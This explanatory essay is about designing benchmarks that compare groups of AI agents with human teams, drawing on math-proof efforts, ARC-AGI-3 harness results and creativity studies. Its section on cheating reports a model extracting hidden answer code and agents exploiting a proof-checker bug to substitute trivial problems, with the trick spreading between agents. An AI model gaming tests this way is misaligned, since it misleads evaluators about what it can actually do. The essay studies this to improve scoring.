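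OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It gave all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. Some groups received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require proving smoothness, and others received the versions that require disproving it. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result.

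The groups tried different approaches, and agents could send messages only within their own group. OpenAI later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received ideas from other groups found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

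The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. The agents therefore spent most of their effort working alone, though a few well-timed messages can matter a great deal. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, enough to pay a mathematician $100 an hour for about 32 working years.

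People also chose the problems, decided when to move the agents and arranged the exchange of ideas between groups. The achievement therefore belongs to a research laboratory that used a large group of agents, and it doesn't show what the agents would have done after a single instruction.

### Whether the proof is right

A computer has checked the Lean version of the proof. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) explains that a Lean check confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem.

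Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code for OpenAI's proof with the written paper in October and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution and that the mismatch is probably not fatal. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

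NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians interviewed in September believed the proof was technically correct but were finding the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from. The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution when OpenAI announced it, and its rules require a solution to stand for two years after publication before it can win the prize. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

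On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared, nobody outside their team had checked the proof, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that it relies on. The result was still unconfirmed in late November, whereas the proof for the forced problem had been machine-checked and mathematicians largely believed it.

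### How much the 10,000 agents mattered

Noam Brown's view that the multi-agent method deserves less than 10% of the credit is an informed judgement, not a measurement. He works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, so he had little reason to play down the method, though his company benefits when people admire the model. Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that a single agent would have found the proof eventually and the group only found it sooner.

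If so, Ord's parallel exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 implies that the 1,000 agents that Brown thought might have done nearly as well would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of 88 hours, and that one agent would have needed one to six years. The estimate for one agent assumes that it could keep a proof of this size in order for years, which nobody has shown.

OpenAI could test Brown's estimate by giving 10,000 agents the same model, prompts and token budget but no way to exchange results. It would also have to leave out the Codex summaries, since these pass information between groups. If the separate agents found a proof, coordination would at most have made the search faster. Using an easier problem, such as the one that took nearly 100 agents 50 hours, would make it practical to repeat the test.

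### An open problem as a human reference

If a problem has been open for decades, the pooled human score on it is zero, but how strong a baseline that is depends on how hard people tried to solve it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems, raises the question of how hard people had tried to solve the first open problems that AI solved.

How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to how much effort people have spent on it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been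 done by the 1990s". If he is right, the problem stayed open because too few people worked on it, and a group of agents supplied the missing labour.

Navier–Stokes had attracted far more people, and they were making progress. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. One way to measure the agents' contribution is to estimate how long mathematicians would have taken without them. If mathematicians had a 5% chance of solving it each year, the agents brought the answer forward by about 20 years on average, compared with two years if the chance was 50%. Nobody knows the true chance, but Hairer's remark suggests a shorter wait than the problem's age would.

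A field's score can also be about to change. On the day of the November announcement about fluids, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several Lean checkers, and that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof months earlier, written without AI. If his draft is correct, people had already proved the hypothesis without AI while the field's published score of zero suggested they couldn't.

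It is also getting harder to say what people can do without AI. Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI in their work, so their progress isn't a purely human reference. Researchers who want such a reference will need to record who worked on a problem, for how long and with which tools, ideally before an AI system attempts it.

### From one success to a rate

One proof shows that a system can solve a problem of this kind at least once. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" that leaves other questions open. To calculate a success rate, we also need to know how many similar problems the system tried and failed to solve.

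In September, six of the seven Millennium problems were open, and OpenAI's effort solved one. Even if that counts as one success in six fair attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 60%. The attempts weren't fair, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. Moving them was sensible for getting a proof, but it makes the result a poor measure of the success rate. OpenAI's later report of 90 solutions among 500 leading open problems is more informative because it gives the number of problems as well as the number of successes.

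FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems of which GPT-6 Astra solved two, also fixes the budget. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, and that every failed attempt, by any model, ran out of budget. Astra's success rate was 3%, though with so few successes the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

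The result doesn't distinguish one agent's performance from a group's, because the harness lets the model hand work to helper agents and some attempts may have used them. Epoch could find out whether the helpers improved performance by running the same problems with that option switched off.

Epoch also made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different arrangements of agents. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

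| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| The rest | 0 of 172 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If every problem had been equally hard, Astra would have solved about 13 different problems at least once at that rate. Instead, it solved two on every attempt, three on only some attempts, and the others never, so extra attempts helped with only a few problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, 11 times as much as the official run's roughly $20,000, and solved two and a half times as many problems.

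A model can also find a correct argument and still fail the test, because it has to write the proof in Lean. For one Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved earlier, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. The 3% may therefore understate how often Astra finds the mathematical idea. Mathematicians would face the same obstacle, since most don't write proofs in Lean.

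The human reference for this set depends heavily on the budget. At $100 an hour, $300 buys three hours of a mathematician's time, and hardly anyone would expect a mathematician to solve one of these problems that quickly. Astra is therefore probably ahead of any individual on an equal budget. The mathematicians who had tried and failed to solve the problems had spent far more than three hours on them, but nobody knows how much more.

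By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions, according to Epoch AI's list on the benchmark's page. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 25% pools the results of everyone who tried, with or without AI and on any budget, so it can't be compared with Astra's 3%. Later models may also learn the published solutions in training, so a fair test of them would have to leave out the solved problems. With fewer problems, the measured rate would be less certain.

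## Building a benchmark for groups

Researchers have compared groups of agents with human teams and with agents working separately, but seldom with both on the same tasks and budget. A benchmark for groups would make both comparisons. Its designer has to find tasks that a group can share, recruit human teams, build a harness, choose a scoring rule and pay for enough runs. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a false superhuman result or hide a real one.

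### Tasks that a group can share

Most benchmark problems are small enough for one person to finish. METR uses a suite of software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model would complete half the time. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer. The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more, enough to occupy two people for a full working day.

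Longer tasks don't necessarily suit groups. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR wants tasks that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By its reasoning, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule makes sense for testing a single agent, but it excludes much of the work a group could share. A benchmark of a thousand unrelated problems, though, would mostly measure how many agents the group had.

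Two numbers describe how far a task divides. One is the total work, W, in hours. The other is the critical path, D, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. A group of n equally fast workers needs at least

max(W/n, D)

hours. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to write, including a 20-hour chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Ten workers need at least 20 hours, and so do a thousand. No group can be more than five times as fast as one worker on this task, however well its members cooperate. If the critical path were 100 hours, extra workers would be useless.

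A benchmark for groups needs tasks that can be divided among agents but whose parts affect each other. In a national railway timetable, for example, planners can work on different regions at the same time, but a change in one region can make trains miss their connections in the next.

Tasks like this are expensive to time. METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Three attempts at a 200-hour task would cost $60,000 at $100 an hour, and 50 such tasks would cost $3 million. Projects that a company has already finished and has timesheets for, such as moving a large program to a new database, would be cheaper to use. The company would have to keep the finished work private, because otherwise the work could end up in a model's training data.

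### Recruiting human teams

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) recruited 462 people in 114 teams and paid them £15 each for about an hour, or roughly £7,000 in all. The cost was low because each task took at most 12 minutes and most participants were students or looking for work. Five specialists at $100 an hour would cost $20,000 for a 40-hour week, so having ten such teams do a single week-long task would cost $200,000.

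The participants formed their teams when they signed up. New teams are probably a weak reference for groups of agents, because people who have just met don't know who is good at what. In a NASA flight-simulator experiment published in 1986, tired airline crews who had just spent several days flying together performed better than rested crews who had not. A designer can recruit teams that already work together, such as a company's security staff, or let new teams practise on similar tasks first.

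A human baseline also depends on how well the testers know the work. METR's testers average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An agent that matches their time could still be slower than the engineers who maintain the software.

Banning human teams from using AI gives a cleaner measure of human ability but makes the test less realistic, since professionals who normally work with AI may be out of practice without it. The best solution is to test some teams with AI and others without. Comparing the agents with unaided teams shows whether the agents outperform people. The comparison with AI-assisted teams shows whether an employer would do better to replace its staff with the agents or give the staff AI tools.

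Human baselines are often unavailable or inconsistent, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing Wei and colleagues (2025). One published checklist that can help is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It calls for reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, their scores, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of comparison.

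These items would suit most subjects, but they count people rather than teams. "Sixty biologists" could mean 60 people working alone, 12 teams of five, or one large laboratory. A version for teams should add the number and size of the teams, how long their members had worked together, how they communicated, and who divided the work.

The report should also say which human score it uses. For ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, where the score depends on how few actions a player needs. An AI system that scored 60% would be above the estimated average but well below the 100% figure.

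### What the harness contributes

The same model can get very different scores in different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
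|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best score with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their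 best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

Readers can easily miss a change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

A harness for a group also carries messages between agents, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the agents share a log. They can use it to tell each other what they have found, but each agent can also use it to remember its own work. If separate agents have no log, the group's lead may come from better memory rather than communication. Testing both memory settings with and without messages would separate the two effects. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

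| | Agents can't exchange messages | Agents can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Poor memory | 30% | 55% |
| Good memory | 60% | 65% |

The coordination gain is 25 points with poor memory but only 5 with good memory. Comparing a group with good memory to separate agents with poor memory would show a gain of 35 points, most of it due to better memory. A simple remedy is to give every separate agent a private log with the same features as the group's shared log.

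The harness can also make large groups look worse than they are. If every agent posts one 500-token message an hour and reads all the others, five agents produce 2,500 tokens an hour and 100 agents produce 50,000. Messages alone would fill a 200,000-token memory in 80 hours for the small group and in four hours for the large one. If scores fall as groups get larger, a better message filter might then eliminate the drop.

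ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness and labels them. A benchmark for groups could do the same, with a common harness for comparing models and a second one in which developers may use their own tools. It would also need to label the conditions human teams work under, because a team that can share documents and talk all day has a different "harness" from one that can only send short text messages.

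### When agents cheat

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends enormously on how it scores such runs:

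| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This prevents a model from getting credit for work it didn't do, but it can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

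Groups create another problem because cheating can spread. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

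If the agents had worked separately, most of them might never have found the bug in the test. Counting cheating as success could therefore make the gain from coordination look large when the agents had only told each other about the bug.

The opposite rule, failing a group if any member cheats, is too harsh for large groups. If each of 50 agents independently has a 2% chance of cheating during a run, at least one will cheat in about 64% of runs. The other agents might have solved the task without using anything the cheater found. A fairer rule is to fail a run only if its final answer depends on the cheating. Reviewers would have to trace where the answer came from, which is hard when agents exchange millions of messages. They could use software to flag suspicious runs and then check those by hand, as METR does for single agents. Publishing the score under all three rules would show how much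 it depends on the reviewers' decisions.

### Scoring work without a right answer

Some work has no answer key, so people have to judge it. Hu and colleagues compared AI and human teams on six problems, such as reducing plastic waste and coping with an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". Each team submitted one idea per problem. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea in under 100 words of plain language to hide differences in style. Five trained human judges then rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had produced them.

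The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score. The 4,541 ideas from AI teams averaged 0.297 and the 341 from human teams averaged 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a random AI idea would score higher than a random human idea about 86% of the time. The AI ideas were much more novel than the human ideas but about equally useful.

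The main statistical test treated every idea as a separate observation, although each human team contributed up to three. Ideas from one team may resemble each other, in which case they provide less information than ideas from different teams. With m ideas per team and a correlation of ρ between them, N ideas are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the 341 human ideas would count as about 213. The researchers also ran analyses that allowed for this. In the most cautious of their models, the estimated AI lead was 0.132, with a 95% interval from 0.086 to 0.179, so counting ideas instead of teams didn't create the result.

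The number of ideas each side produced distorts the comparison of their best ideas more seriously. AI produced all ten of the most creative ideas on each of the six problems, 60 in total. But it also produced 93% of all the ideas in the study, so it would have supplied about 56 of the 60 even if both sides had been equally good. People supplied 12 of the 60 most novel ideas and 15 of the 60 most useful, three to four times their share of all ideas, but their ideas were rarely both novel and useful. A fairer measure is the score that the best 5% of each side's ideas exceeded, which was 0.47 for AI and 0.31 for people.

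Most of the groups' lead over the human teams didn't come from coordination, because single agents already outscored those teams, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306. For each of the three models with a single-agent comparison, the single agents' lead was roughly 70–80% as large as the best group's. The remainder may still overstate the benefit of coordination, because the researchers picked each model's best group arrangement after seeing the scores.

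In a closer control, agents proposed and rated ideas, then submitted the highest-rated one without discussion. With GPT-4.1, this control scored 0.212, compared with 0.308 for the best form of discussion. With o3 at its high reasoning setting, the control scored 0.322, and the forms of discussion scored between 0.322 and 0.345. Discussion therefore helped GPT-4.1, the weaker model, a lot but helped o3 very little.

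The study is good evidence that AI teams produce better short proposals than newly formed human teams, mostly students, who had 12 minutes per problem. It doesn't show that AI teams outperform professional designers who have a week. Nobody carried out the ideas, so "useful" means that a short description looked practical. Benchmark designers could test whether the ideas work in practice by having a company try out a random sample of each group's ideas.

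### How many runs are enough

When a hundred agents work together on one task, they share messages and mistakes and produce one result. Their success or failure therefore counts as one observation, not a hundred.

A small number of runs leaves a great deal of uncertainty. For three successes in ten, like the first complete runs of the 32-step network exercise, an exact 95% confidence interval goes from about 7% to 65%. The usual textbook formula, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), works badly with so few runs. After ten failures in ten attempts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if success were impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail results. For a success rate p in n runs, the Wilson interval is

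(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 11–60% for three successes in ten and 0–28% for none in ten.

Coordination gain is even less certain because it is the difference between two measured scores. Suppose a group succeeds in six of ten runs and separate agents with the same total budget succeed in three of ten. The estimated gain is 30 points, but the 95% interval extends from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 60. Reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 50% takes around 90 runs for the group and 90 for the separate agents. If each run uses 100 agents for 12 hours at $20 per agent per hour, the group's 90 runs alone would cost over $2 million.

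Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks usually gives a more precise average. METR found that agents running on GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks lasting about two hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If new tasks follow this pattern and the agent succeeds half the time on those with mixed results, 60 runs spread over ten tasks give an average with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. One run on each of 60 tasks reduces the error to about 6 points.

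Graded scores can also reduce the number of runs needed. If two groups fail to finish a program but one passes 80% of the tests and the other 10%, a pass-or-fail score discards a useful difference. The designer should choose the grading rule before seeing the results, or the choice could favour one side.

### Keeping the test hard

A fixed test becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its apparent ceiling. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ − s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

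R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. By this measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

The exact share depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test with 400 questions had only 20, the square root of 400. If the top score on that test is 95% and the fifth-best is 92%, the index is 0.86, which they class as high. With all 400 questions, the index would be 0.05, which they class as low. When they used the full question counts on their own data, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but more than 80% moved to a different class.

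Among the 60 benchmarks studied, keeping test questions secret made little difference, though only four were private. Benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer, perhaps partly because of differences in age.

Saturation is a more urgent problem when testing groups, because a high single-agent score leaves little room to show a gain from coordination. That room shrank quickly on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% before Astra reached 62.7% in the Standard harness. Genewein and colleagues warn that groups of agents can quickly exhaust static tests, and that human answers stop being a useful standard once the agents surpass them.

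Head-to-head contests have no maximum score because the opponents can keep improving. They suit security, where defenders face real attackers. But a rating only measures results against other contestants, so people have to stay in the contest to provide a comparison with human performance. An organiser also needs nearly 800 games to reliably distinguish a 55% win rate from the 50% expected between equal opponents, and few human teams could play that many.

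Open problems, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős, have no answer key to leak and can test a group against a whole field. But success is so rare that they are of little use for measuring small differences between groups. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that open-ended goals in general give sparse feedback, which makes measurement slow and noisy.

For routine comparisons with human teams, adjustable difficulty is the most promising option. A program generates each task with its answer and can make the next one harder, so no side would reach a maximum score. In a search test, for example, it could hide a chain of clues in an invented archive. Adding documents gives a group more reading to divide, while adding clues lengthens the critical path, the series of steps that must be done in order. Testers could then find the archive size and chain length at which a human team, a group of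 agents and the same number of agents working separately each succeed half the time.

The risk is that developers train their models on the generator's patterns. If every clue in the archive is a date, an agent can learn to ignore everything else. A designer would need several private generators, and some real tasks to check that success on the invented ones carries over. Designing tests that don't saturate at human level and measuring how groups improve with more computing power are open research problems, according to Genewein and colleagues.

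### What a report should state

Even a well-designed test is hard to check if the report doesn't explain how it worked. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with the STREAM standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

Readers need at least six pieces of information to assess a claim about a group of agents. The examples below describe an imaginary test on 60 generated archives.

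| Item | Example of an adequate statement |
|---|---|
| Human reference | The average of 12 teams of five professional researchers. Each team had worked together for at least six months, used no AI and searched five of the archives. |
| Budget | Eight hours per archive for each side, with $4,000 in wages for a human team and $4,000 of computing, at the prices on the test date, for a group of 20 agents. |
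| Independent-attempts baseline | Twenty agents on the same model, with the same time and total computing but no messages between them. The same rule chose the final answer for both AI sides. |
| Harness | Published code, with a shared log for the group and a private log with the same features for each separate agent. |
| Scoring rule | The share of archives where the final answer was correct. Answers that depended on cheating counted as failures, and the report also gives the scores under the other two treatments. |
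| Number of runs | One group run, one set of separate agents and one human team per archive, with 95% intervals for each score and for the differences between them. |
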